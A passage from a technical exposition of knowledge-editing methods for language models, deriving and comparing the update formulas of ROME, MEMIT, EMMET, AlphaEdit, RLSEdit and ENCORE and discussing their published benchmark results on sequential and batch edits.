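which is ROME's update multiplied by q/(λ + q). Both have rank one, as *O-Edit* (2024) notes, and they change outputs for the same inputs in the same proportions. MEMIT just stops before reaching v*. As λ goes to zero the fraction goes to one, and the update becomes ROME's. This is also the recursive least-squares step from before, with a weight of 1/λ on the new pair.

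In the toy memory with old keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), the edit at k* = (1, 0) had q = 1 and r = (0, 2). With λ = 1, MEMIT writes half of the residual:

Ŵ = [[1, 0], [1, 0]]

The output for (1, 0) moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), halfway to the target (1, 2). The output for (1, 1) stays at (1, 1), as it did with ROME.

We can find the fraction without inverting anything. If the edit writes a fraction s of the residual, the preservation term is λs²‖r‖²/q and the memorization term is (1 − s)²‖r‖². Their sum is smallest at s = q/(λ + q). In the toy case, the sum is 4 for ROME's full edit, 4 for no edit, and 2 for the half edit.

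With realistic settings, the fraction can be well below one. In GPT-J, the average key score computed with Σ is 16,384, and MEMIT at λ = 15,000 would write only 52% of the residual for a key with that score. A key would need a score of 135,000, about eight times the average, for MEMIT to write 90%. The keys of subjects probably have high scores, because names are rarer than commas and common words.

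A weaker write also changes other outputs less. At 52% of ROME's strength, the squared change is 27% of ROME's.

### Several exact constraints

EMMET keeps ROME's strictness and demands ŴK* = V* for all E facts at once. The Lagrangian argument goes through as before, with one multiplier column per fact, and gives

ΔC = ΛK*ᵀ, so Δ = ΛK*ᵀC⁻¹

Applying Δ to K* must produce R. If we write Q for the matrix K*ᵀC⁻¹K*, this means ΛQ = R, and the complete update is

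Δ = RQ⁻¹K*ᵀC⁻¹

Q is only E × E. Its diagonal holds the key scores of the new facts, and the other entries measure how much each pair of edits would interfere. With one fact, Q is the number q and K*ᵀC⁻¹ is uᵀ, so the formula reduces to ruᵀ/q, which is ROME's update.

The factor Q⁻¹ stops the edits from interfering with each other. In the first example, the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and the CN Tower's key is (0.6, 0.8). If C is the identity and we added two separately computed ROME edits, the Space Needle's output would move by r₁ + 0.6r₂ instead of r₁. In EMMET, Q⁻¹ cancels the extra 0.6r₂.

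This cancellation may require a large change over the preserved keys. EMMET's total squared change over those keys is the trace of RQ⁻¹Rᵀ, which for one fact is ‖r‖²/q. If both residuals in the example have length one and point the same way, the total is 2/(1 + 0.6) = 1.25. If they point in opposite directions, it is 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. For keys that overlap by 0.99, the two totals are about 1 and 200. Two facts about the same landmark in one batch could have keys that overlap nearly this much, because the key comes from the landmark's name, whatever the fact is.

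Large batches raise the cost even if no two facts conflict. Let the new keys be independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution as the preserved keys, with unrelated residuals of equal length, and let C be exact. The mean squared change on other text is then, on average,

E‖r‖²/(D − E − 1)

For GPT-2 XL, 1,024 facts would change a typical output by about 44% of the length of one residual, and 4,096 facts would change it by 133%. With more than 6,400 facts, the keys can't be linearly independent, so Q has no inverse and in general no matrix satisfies all the constraints.

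### The constant that makes EMMET inexact

Even for smaller batches, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli found that Q was often ill-conditioned. They stabilized EMMET by replacing Q with Q + αI. After trying several values over multiple batch sizes, they settled on α = 0.1. (This α is a fixed constant and has nothing to do with the interference ratio α(k).)

The stabilized method is MEMIT under another name. Start from the identity

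(Q + αI)K*ᵀ = K*ᵀC⁻¹(αC + K*K*ᵀ)

Both sides equal αK*ᵀ + K*ᵀC⁻¹K*K*ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of Q + αI on the left and by the inverse of αC + K*K*ᵀ on the right gives

K*ᵀ(αC + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹ = (Q + αI)⁻¹K*ᵀC⁻¹

When both sides are multiplied on the left by R, the left side is MEMIT's update with λ = α, and the right side is stabilized EMMET's update. If EMMET's C already includes a preservation weight, the equivalent λ is α times that weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues use the same kind of identity in an appendix to turn EMMET's added constant into a multiple of C.

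Stabilized EMMET therefore does not satisfy its constraints exactly. For a single fact, it writes the fraction q/(α + q) of the residual, or 91% in the toy case, where q = 1.

An experiment in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* supports this conclusion, although Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli interpret it differently. They varied the preservation weight for both methods and found that MEMIT and EMMET reached the same peak performance on all three models tested, but EMMET needed a larger weight. They attribute this to EMMET's stronger memorization constraint, which they say requires more preservation to balance it. But if the constraint were exact, the weight would have no effect, because multiplying C by a constant cancels out of RQ⁻¹K*ᵀC⁻¹, just as it does in ROME. The weight affects EMMET only because of α. It follows from the algebra that, at α = 0.1, EMMET's performance curve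 should be MEMIT's shifted to weights ten times as large.

Their tests went up to 10,000 facts in one batch. GPT-2 XL's keys have only 6,400 dimensions, so an EMMET update of that size is possible for this model only with the added constant.

Besides preventing rounding errors, the constant keeps the weight change small by leaving mostly unwritten the facts that would need the largest changes to write exactly. In the earlier example of two keys that overlap by 0.99, with C as the identity and residuals of length one, stabilized EMMET at α = 0.1 writes 95% of the residuals if they agree but only 9% if they are opposed. In the opposed case, the total squared change falls from 200 to about 1.7.

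### Are exact single edits better?

ROME has no such constant, so comparing ROME and MEMIT on single facts does test whether exactness helps. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli made this comparison on 1,000 random CounterFact facts, using r-ROME, a more stable version of ROME's code. They first edited a single layer with both methods, layer 17 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. They then repeated the comparison with edits spread over several layers. The last column gives the overall scores for the spread edits.

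| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Locality | Overall | Overall, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 97.90 | 75.31 | 89.57 | 89.93 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.85 | 75.21 | 89.51 | 89.87 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 97.25 | 81.94 | 92.34 | 92.35 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.05 | 82.06 | 92.34 | 92.31 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 100.0 | 96.70 | 80.79 | 91.69 | 90.60 |
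| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 91.70 | 82.83 | 90.86 | 90.63 |

The methods are practically indistinguishable on the GPT models. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found the same for Llama-3-8B, with overall scores of 94.15 for ROME and 94.10 for MEMIT.

When only one layer of Llama-2 is edited, MEMIT scores 5 points lower than ROME on paraphrases and 2 points higher on locality, as one would expect if q/(λ + q) is noticeably below one in this model. The weaker write barely affects efficacy, since the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one.

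Meng and colleagues had already seen this pattern on GPT-J. When they wrote only a few facts, ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases and slightly worse on locality. They thought ROME's hard constraint was probably the reason, but ROME also changed only one layer, while MEMIT changed six. When both methods change one layer, the paraphrase gap on GPT-J is only 0.2 points, so the hard constraint explains little of what they saw on that model, though it may well explain the gap on Llama-2.

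### Batches and damage to other abilities

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli compared MEMIT with stabilized EMMET on CounterFact and on zsRE, a set of question-answering facts. The two methods performed almost identically at batch sizes up to 10,000. MEMIT was slightly better on Llama-2 when they edited one layer, and EMMET was slightly better when they edited several.

Large edits were known to harm a model's general abilities. EMMET's developers suspected that MEMIT's approximate memorization was a possible cause, and hoped that exact edits might leave other knowledge intact. To test this, they wrote five separate batches of 256 facts into Llama-2 and measured the edited models on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests: judging sentiment, detecting paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and recognizing grammatical sentences. EMMET and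 MEMIT degraded the model to a similar extent.

With the same keys and target values, an exact edit changes the preserved outputs at least as much as a MEMIT edit does, and usually more, so the objective gives no reason to expect the hoped-for improvement. *O-Edit* also warns that ROME's constraint may be too strict and may disrupt existing knowledge.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* explains the missing advantage by pointing to the target key. The key is an average over 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, so it only approximates the ideal key for the fact, and an approximate key may not benefit from an exact write. This explanation has some merit. Because W is linear, fixing the output for an average key fixes only the average of the outputs over those 50 contexts. The output in each context can still miss v*, and a small shortfall in strength could be hard to detect among these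 misses.

But the results don't require this explanation. For single facts, MEMIT's update is q/(λ + q) times ROME's even if the key is perfect, so the scores will be similar whenever q is much larger than λ. In the batch tests, neither method wrote the facts exactly. The tests compared MEMIT at one preservation weight with MEMIT at another, so we can't tell from the methods' agreement whether exactness matters.

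The experiments of Yoon and colleagues on Llama-3-8B suggest that for large batches it matters a great deal. They wrote 1,024 facts at once into layer 1 and varied MEMIT's λ:

| λ | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.6 | 89.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 | 73.5 |
| 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
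| 500,000 | 43.6 | 39.8 | 87.1 | 50.4 |

(Two more rows, for λ = 1 and λ = 10, repeat the single-edit scores of MEMIT and ROME digit for digit and are probably a copying error.)

At small λ the edit should be nearly exact, and its overall score of about 73.5 is close to the 74.2 that Yoon and colleagues report for EMMET with its constant at zero. Raising λ to 50,000 improved locality by 20 points and also raised efficacy. In a batch this large, writing every fact exactly seems to do enough damage to spoil some of the new facts too, as happened with single EMMET edits when the sample was too small.

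Keys in this model have 14,336 entries, so at λ = 100,000 a single edit at a key of average score would apply only 13% of its residual. Efficacy in the table is still 88% at this λ, which suggests that the keys of subjects score well above average.

When Yoon and colleagues raised EMMET's constant from 0 to 0.01 in the same study, efficacy fell from 94.1% to 70.6% but locality stayed near 53%. If this constant is α, locality should have risen as the edits became weaker, as it does in the MEMIT table at high λ. They describe it only as an update constant, so it may play a different role in their code. Alternatively, rounding errors may have affected the inverse.

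### Spreading an edit over several layers

As published, MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers, but one can use this procedure without the objective, or the objective without it. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli stress that earlier comparisons of ROME and MEMIT confused the effect of the objective with the effect of dividing edits, because nobody had spread ROME's edits across layers or restricted MEMIT to one layer.

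Meng and colleagues first search, at the last layer L of the chosen range, for a hidden state that makes the model give the new answer. Then they work upwards from the lowest layer in the range. At each layer l, they measure the remaining gap between the hidden state at L and its target, divide it by L − l + 1 (the number of layers still to edit, including the current one), and write that share into the layer's W with the MEMIT formula. They rerun the model before editing the next layer, because each change alters the keys in the layers above.

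In GPT-2 XL the range is layers 13 to 17. Their shares of the remaining gap are, in order, a fifth, a quarter, a third, a half and all of it. If every layer writes its full share and the hidden state carries it upwards unchanged, each layer closes a fifth of the original gap. If every layer writes only half its share, as happens when q = λ, the five layers together still close 75% of the gap, compared with 50% for a single layer, because later layers make up for part of what earlier ones did not write.

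This could explain why the difference between ROME and MEMIT on Llama-2 nearly disappears when the edits cover layers 4 to 8. MEMIT's paraphrase score rises from 91.7% to 98.0% and its locality falls from 82.8% to 77.8%, as a stronger write should cause. Spreading edits across layers can't alone explain the lower score of 83.6 that Gupta and colleagues obtained for single EMMET edits of GPT-2 XL, since ROME edits spread across layers reach 89.9 here.

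It is less clear how much spreading protects other inputs, because the shifts accumulate in the hidden state. A token with the same interference ratio in all five layers ends up with the same total shift as from one large edit, even though the squared lengths of five shifts of r/5 sum to only ‖r‖²/5. Spreading reduces the total shift only to the extent that the ratios vary from layer to layer. If they varied independently around zero, the typical shift would fall to about 45% of that from a single layer.

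MEMIT on a single layer could write batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and 256 in Llama-2. For larger batches, spreading the update over several layers improved the results for the two GPT models but not for Llama-2. With six layers of GPT-J, Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts at once and measured 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% locality, down from 83.5% before the edit.

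Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that dividing one residual is a mistake. Using 200 CounterFact facts, they replaced the MLP's output at one layer at a time with the value that MEMIT would write there, and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. It rose by nearly 1 at the last layer in the range, but by less than 0.7 at the other layers and less than 0.1 at the first. When they instead searched for a value separately at each layer, the probability rose by nearly 1 at every layer.

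This test is biased against spreading because it tests the first layer without the others, and that layer is supposed to supply only a fifth or a sixth of the shift. A better argument is that the value MEMIT writes also points in a different direction from the one found by a separate search, and the two directions differ more the further the layer is from L.

Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error in the weights. One of its terms grows in proportion to the distance L − l, but only because of a loose step in the proof. MEMIT divides the residual by L − l + 1, and keeping that divisor gives a factor of (L − l)/(L − l + 1), which never exceeds one.

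Their alternative, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the range and runs a separate search for the target value at each. They added it to MEMIT and three related methods and tested it on three models and two datasets, writing successive batches of facts into each model. Performance improved by 35.59% on average. Because the edits accumulated, this figure reflects both any gain within one batch and a slower build-up of damage across batches.

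## How does the formula change with stricter preservation or repeated edits?

Anyone who keeps a model up to date applies the formula again and again, each time to a matrix that earlier edits have already changed. The objectives of ROME and MEMIT have no term for those earlier edits. Later methods add one, and some also tighten preservation or limit the size of the update. Let Kₚ be the matrix whose columns are the keys of earlier edits, and let Δ be the change Ŵ − W as before. One objective then covers all of these methods:

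λ‖ΔK‖² + ‖ΔK* − R‖² + μ‖ΔKₚ‖² + ν‖Δ‖²

The four terms penalize changes at the preserved keys, errors on the new pairs, changes at the keys of earlier edits, and the size of the update. Setting the derivative to zero, as for MEMIT, gives

Δ = RK*ᵀ(λC + K*K*ᵀ + μKₚKₚᵀ + νI)⁻¹

For one new fact, put everything in the bracket except k*k*ᵀ into a single matrix, A = λC + μKₚKₚᵀ + νI. By the Sherman–Morrison formula,

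Δ = r(A⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (1 + k*ᵀA⁻¹k*)

Each edit in the family that writes one key-value pair therefore has rank one, and the methods differ only in A. Setting A = λC gives MEMIT's update, which approaches ROME's as λ goes to zero.

Three later methods use more of the terms. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) forbids changes at the preserved keys instead of penalizing them. ENCORE, from *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), adds the size term to MEMIT. RLSEdit, from *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, uses all four terms.

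| Method | Preserved keys | New pairs | Keys of earlier edits | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, EMMET | penalty | exact | none | none |
| MEMIT | penalty | penalty | none | none |
| AlphaEdit | no change allowed | penalty | penalty | penalty |
| ENCORE | penalty | penalty | none | penalty |
| RLSEdit | penalty | penalty | penalty | penalty |

### A second edit can damage the first

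The toy memory with old keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) shows what happens without the third term. The first ROME edit produced

Ŵ = [[1, 0], [2, −1]]

which returns (1, 2) for the key (1, 0). Now a second edit should make the output for (0, 1) equal to (2, 1). C hasn't changed, so u = (−1, 2) and q = 2, as in the earlier example with this key. The current output for (0, 1) is (0, −1), which makes the residual r = (2, 1) − (0, −1) = (2, 2). The update ruᵀ/q is [[−1, 2], [−1, 2]], and the new matrix is

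[[0, 2], [1, 1]]

After the second edit, the matrix returns (2, 1) for (0, 1), as required, but it now returns (0, 1) instead of (1, 2) for the first edited key. That key's interference ratio is −1/2, so the second edit moved its output by −r/2.

Solving both constraints together gives

[[1, 2], [2, 1]]

and both edits hold. The preserved key (1, 1) pays for this. Its output was (1, 1) originally and is (2, 2) after the two separate edits, but the joint solution moves it to (3, 3). In two dimensions, two exact edits determine the whole matrix and leave no freedom to protect anything else.

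ROME in effect gives a new fact infinite weight while writing it and no weight afterwards, because the matrix C is still computed only from the sampled text, where the edited fact's key may rarely appear.

### Adding the earlier keys to C

A simple remedy is to add each edited key to C before the next edit. If the first key enters with weight w, the matrix for the second edit is

C + w(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ = [[2 + w, 1], [1, 1]]

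The interference ratio is then −1/(2 + w) at the first edited key and (1 + w)/(2 + w) at the preserved key (1, 1).

| Weight w | Output for (1, 0), target (1, 2) | Output for (1, 1), originally (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 1 | (0.33, 1.33) | (2.33, 2.33) |
| 8 | (0.8, 1.8) | (2.8, 2.8) |
| infinite | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |

A larger weight moves the result steadily from the separate edits towards the joint solution.

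This is what recursive least squares does. After each write it adds the new key to the second-moment matrix, and it updates the inverse directly:

(C + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹ − uuᵀ/(1 + q)

After the first toy edit, with u = (1, −1) and q = 1, the inverse changes from [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] to [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]], which corresponds to the row for w = 1. For GPT-2 XL, updating the inverse this way takes about 80 million multiplications per key, compared with 44 billion for factoring C again. González-Martínez and colleagues include forgetting factors in their depth-memory version, so that older pairs count for less. An editor would normally omit these factors, since a correction should not fade with age.

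RLSEdit applies the recursion to model editing. After t edits, its matrix minimizes

‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖² + … + ‖ŴKₜ − Vₜ‖² + ν‖Ŵ − W₀‖² + λ‖ŴK − V‖²

where W₀ is the matrix before any editing, Kᵢ and Vᵢ hold the keys and target values of edit i, and K and V are the preserved pairs. It looks as if one would have to refit every earlier fact each time. But when the current matrix already minimizes the objective for the first t − 1 edits, the normal equations remove the cross terms, as they did when the preservation term replaced the stored values V. What remains is the four-term objective with μ = 1. Protecting the current outputs of the earlier keys therefore gives the same matrix as solving for all the edits at once, and the order of the edits doesn't matter.

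The equivalence requires fixed keys and target values, so it is only approximate when a method edits several layers and the keys in the upper layers shift.

*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* compares RLSEdit with MEMIT and AlphaEdit over 10,000 edits. RLSEdit had the lowest error on the current edit, the smallest drift from W₀ and the smallest change at the preserved keys. RLSEdit minimizes these quantities, so low values alone don't prove that the model answers better. The paper also reports higher edit success and better recall of early edits on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, and better results on reasoning and programming tests. Its theoretical limit on the change at the preserved keys is weaker support, because it is a sum over all the edits and grows with each one.

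Recursive updates can also work without target values. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) multiplies a gradient by (I + S)⁻¹, where S is the sum of the outer products of features from earlier edits.

### AlphaEdit and the null space

The null space of C consists of the directions orthogonal to every preserved key. An update whose rows all lie in this space leaves every preserved output unchanged, however large the update is.

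To find the space, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors eᵢ of C and their eigenvalues σᵢ. With more sampled keys than dimensions, hardly any eigenvalue will be exactly zero, so they discard the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.01 and treat the rest as the null space. If the remaining eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix U, the projection matrix is

P = UUᵀ

Multiplying a vector by P removes its components along the discarded directions and leaves the others unchanged. P is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so P² = P.

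For one edit with no earlier ones, AlphaEdit minimizes

‖Δk* − r‖² + ‖Δ‖²

over the matrices whose rows lie in the approximate null space, which means that Δ = ΔP. For such a matrix, Δk* = ΔPk*, so the problem is an ordinary regularized least-squares problem with the key Pk* in place of k*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ(I + Pk*k*ᵀP) = r(Pk*)ᵀ

Multiplying (Pk*)ᵀ by the bracket on the left only rescales it by 1 + k*ᵀPk*, because P² = P. Hence

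Δ = r(Pk*)ᵀ / (1 + k*ᵀPk*)

The rows of this matrix lie in the permitted space. The matrix has the same form as the general single edit, with P in place of A⁻¹.

ROME's C⁻¹ multiplies the component of k* along each eigenvector eᵢ by 1/σᵢ, which gives less weight to more common directions. AlphaEdit's P multiplies that component by 0 if σᵢ is above the cutoff and by 1 if it is below, which removes the common directions entirely and leaves the others unchanged.

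Suppose the key has three uncorrelated entries, whose mean squared sizes in the sampled text are 100, 1 and 0.005. Only the third direction passes the cutoff. For k* = (10, 1, 1):

- ROME has u = (0.1, 1, 200) and q = 202. It writes all of r at k* and moves the output for the ordinary key (10, 1, 0) by 1% of r.
- AlphaEdit has Pk* = (0, 0, 1) and k*ᵀPk* = 1. It writes half of r at k* and leaves the output for (10, 1, 0) unchanged.

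Both methods rely almost entirely on the rare third direction. If k* were (10, 1, 0), ROME would still write the fact but would change the outputs for existing keys more, while AlphaEdit would write nothing because Pk* would be zero. The rank of P also limits how many facts AlphaEdit can write exactly, even when the penalty on update size is negligible.

### How strict is the guarantee?

Fang and colleagues prove that the preserved outputs stay the same, but the proof assumes eigenvalues of exactly zero. With a cutoff of ε, it shows only that

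‖ΔK‖² ≤ ε‖Δ‖²

The effect of a 0.01 cutoff depends on the scale of C, which cancels out in ROME but not here. If C is the average over the sampled keys, this cutoff allows a single edit to change a typical output by up to 5% of the length of r. If C is the sum over 100,000 keys, the same cutoff is 100,000 times stricter, and few or no directions may pass it.

For a single edit with C invertible, AlphaEdit cannot achieve a smaller total squared change in outputs on the sampled text than ROME does for the same movement of the output for k*. Any update that moves this output by a fraction s of r causes a total squared change of at least s²‖r‖²/q, and ROME's update scaled by s achieves this minimum. If AlphaEdit works better in practice, the reason must be something else, such as its terms for earlier edits and update size, or inputs that the sample represents badly.

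With a true null space, AlphaEdit is also the limit of the four-term objective when ν = 1 and the preservation weight λ goes to infinity. Along each eigenvector, the factor 1/(λσᵢ + 1) goes to 0 if σᵢ is positive and stays at 1 if σᵢ is zero, so A⁻¹ becomes P.

For repeated edits, AlphaEdit adds ‖ΔKₚ‖² and gets

Δ = RK*ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K*K*ᵀP + I)⁻¹

By the same argument as for RLSEdit, this is recursive least squares inside the permitted space.

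### AlphaEdit's results

Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 randomly chosen facts into each of three models, in 20 successive batches of 100. The table shows the CounterFact scores after the last batch. The RECT method regularizes the weight changes to protect the model's general abilities.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
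| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | RECT | 98.8 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
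| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 54.6 | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | RECT | 92.2 | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit outperforms the other methods in every comparison, by a wide margin on Llama-3. Llama-3 also kept its original performance on six language-understanding tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while its performance fell close to zero after 2,000 edits with the other methods. Locality on Llama-3 still fell by about 22 points with AlphaEdit, so the projection fails to preserve many neighbouring facts.

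The table can't show how much of the gain comes from the projection, because AlphaEdit also has the terms for earlier edits and update size. Fang and colleagues print a version of MEMIT's formula that includes the earlier keys, but they used each baseline's original code, so the MEMIT they tested may have lacked that term. In a better test, they added only the projection to MEMIT, RECT and a third method, PRUNE. Editing scores rose by 28% on average and general abilities by 43%.

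Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, object that AlphaEdit restricts the update but leaves k* and v* unchanged. Much of what a target key encodes is not specific to its subject, such as the fact that the subject is a proper noun. They therefore collect the keys of 10,000 subjects, find the directions that account for most of the keys' squared length, and remove those directions from k* before applying AlphaEdit's formula. They also confine the change in the hidden state to two directions, one for the old answer and one for the new. They report much better locality than AlphaEdit at similar efficacy.

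### Later tests of AlphaEdit

An independent replication mostly confirms the published scores at 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", ran the original code and matched efficacy, paraphrase and locality scores closely on all three models. They then continued to 10,000 edits and measured efficacy over all the facts written so far:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
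|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but they leave open the possibility that the 5,000-edit measurement is faulty. The GPT-J row makes the first explanation hard to believe and the second more likely. If 97.8% of 10,000 facts are correct, at least 95% of the first 5,000 must be. If both measurements used the same initial facts, about half of these would have had to become correct again without being edited again.

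The Llama-3-8B result at 10,000 edits looks more reliable, because Gupta and colleagues measured 72.7% in the same situation. For GPT-2 XL, however, they measured 88.6%, far above the 48.5% in the replication. Llama-3-8B also lost general knowledge in the replication, where its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Protection therefore weakens over long sequences of edits, although nobody has established when.

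The replication also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when they passed the probability tests. A bug in the text-generation code caused some of the incoherence, but the problem remained after the bug was fixed. AlphaEdit failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about editing, because the unedited model already chose between the two answers almost at random. The Gemma-2 result is more informative. Gemma-2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, so the change that reaches later layers is no longer simply r.

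### Limiting the size of the update

Preserving outputs for a sample of text doesn't keep the weights close to their old values. The key has only a small component in a rare direction, so an update there needs large weights to produce the shift r. In the earlier example, with k* = (1, 0.2) and mean squared sizes of 1 and 0.01, ROME's update is r(0.2, 4), about four times as long as the simple update.

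Gupta and colleagues measured how the norm of the edited matrices grew in Llama-3-8B over 10,000 edits in batches of 100. It rose to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. Because the hidden state is a sum of contributions from all layers, the edited layers came to dominate it. Layer 8 supplied about 1% of the total length of these contributions before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. They argue that this makes new facts easier to write but overwhelms the other layers' contributions.

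Their remedy is the last term of the objective:

Δ = RK*ᵀ(λC + K*K*ᵀ + νI)⁻¹

This is the same regularization that makes C safely invertible, but with a weight large enough to limit the growth. In the example, adding 0.1 to both mean squared sizes and keeping the exact constraint gives the update r(0.71, 1.43), which is only 1.6 times as long as r. Its mean squared change on the encyclopedia text rises from 0.2‖r‖² to 0.53‖r‖², but on the computer code it falls from 16‖r‖² to 2.6‖r‖². The size term can therefore also reduce the change on kinds of text missing from the sample.

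ENCORE uses this term and also stops the search for v* earlier. The usual search continues until the model gives the new answer an unnaturally high probability. With EMMET, Llama-3-8B gave edited facts an average probability of 0.99, compared with 0.49 for facts learned in training. ENCORE stops as soon as the new answer is the most probable one in every context used for the search. This shortens r, which reduces the damage to other outputs.

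Because Gupta and colleagues tested each change separately, their comparison isolates the effect of the size term. These are the CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 81.0 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | with early stop | 88.4 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 73.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | with size term | 90.9 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 74.9 |
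| Llama-2-7B | with both (ENCORE) | 92.6 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | with early stop | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | with size term | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | with both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 73.7 |

The size term accounts for most of the improvement on Llama-3, but the model's writing became less repetitive only with the early stop. On GPT-2 XL, the term made almost no difference, with overall scores of 74.2 for MEMIT and 74.5 with the term.

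EMMET with the early stop but without the size term scored 77.4 overall on Llama-2 and 74.4 on Llama-3, slightly higher than ENCORE. ENCORE did better on locality and on preserving general abilities, which stayed close to their original level through all 10,000 edits. Gupta and colleagues note that the size term helps EMMET and AlphaEdit much less than MEMIT, which is unsurprising for AlphaEdit because it already has one.

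ENCORE's term limits each batch's change, but the target values can still grow from one batch to the next. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a feedback loop that causes such growth and breaks it by holding the length of v* to a reference value from the original model.

### Doing without C

Some recent editors drop the preserved keys altogether. UltraEdit, one of the methods analyzed in *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), keeps only the terms for new pairs and update size. It replaces the residual with the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output. Before solving, it standardizes every entry of the key and the gradient, using a running mean and standard deviation over all the edits so far. For the keys, this is a rough substitute for whitening, with statistics from edited facts instead of Wikipedia.

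Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 200 batches, and performance collapsed when they removed the normalization. They also found that the second half of the edits went better when they had made the first half beforehand than when they skipped it. Earlier edits provide better statistics for later ones, and this benefit can outweigh the interference from the earlier edits.

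To explain this, Ma and colleagues prove that normalization combined with the size penalty keeps updates bounded and makes them increasingly orthogonal to one another. The proof assumes that the gradient distribution drifts more slowly as editing proceeds. Their measurements are consistent with this assumption, but the assumption is close to the stability they want to explain. Their method, StableEdit, replaces the entry-by-entry scaling of the gradients with full whitening and runs some practice edits first to collect statistics.

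## Do the assumptions hold inside a real language model?

Given the keys and target values, every method in this family solves its least-squares problem correctly, or very nearly so. But the algebra can't show that k* represents the Space Needle in every sentence that mentions it, or that a small change in one layer's output causes only a small change in what the model writes. Testing these assumptions requires measurements on the model itself.

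### One key for every mention

GPT-2 XL reads from left to right, so the key at the last token of "Space Needle" depends on everything before that token and nothing after it. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle belongs to the city of" give exactly the same key. "My cousin got married at the Space Needle" gives a different one, k′, where the edit writes only the fraction α(k′) of the residual. The edited output there misses the target by

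v* − Ŵk′ = W(k* − k′) + (1 − α(k′))r

The term W(k* − k′) is the difference between the two contexts' outputs before the edit. The other term is the part of the residual that the edit does not write, or the amount it overshoots if α(k′) is above 1.

Meng and colleagues average the key over random prefixes to keep this error small. Because the interference ratio is linear in the key, it averages exactly 1 over the contexts used to compute k*, so some receive more than the full residual and others less. The number of prefixes hardly matters. The ROME paper describes 50 in its main text and lists 20 in its appendix. Tripling the 20 left the overall CounterFact score at 89.2, though using no prefixes lowered it to 86.1.

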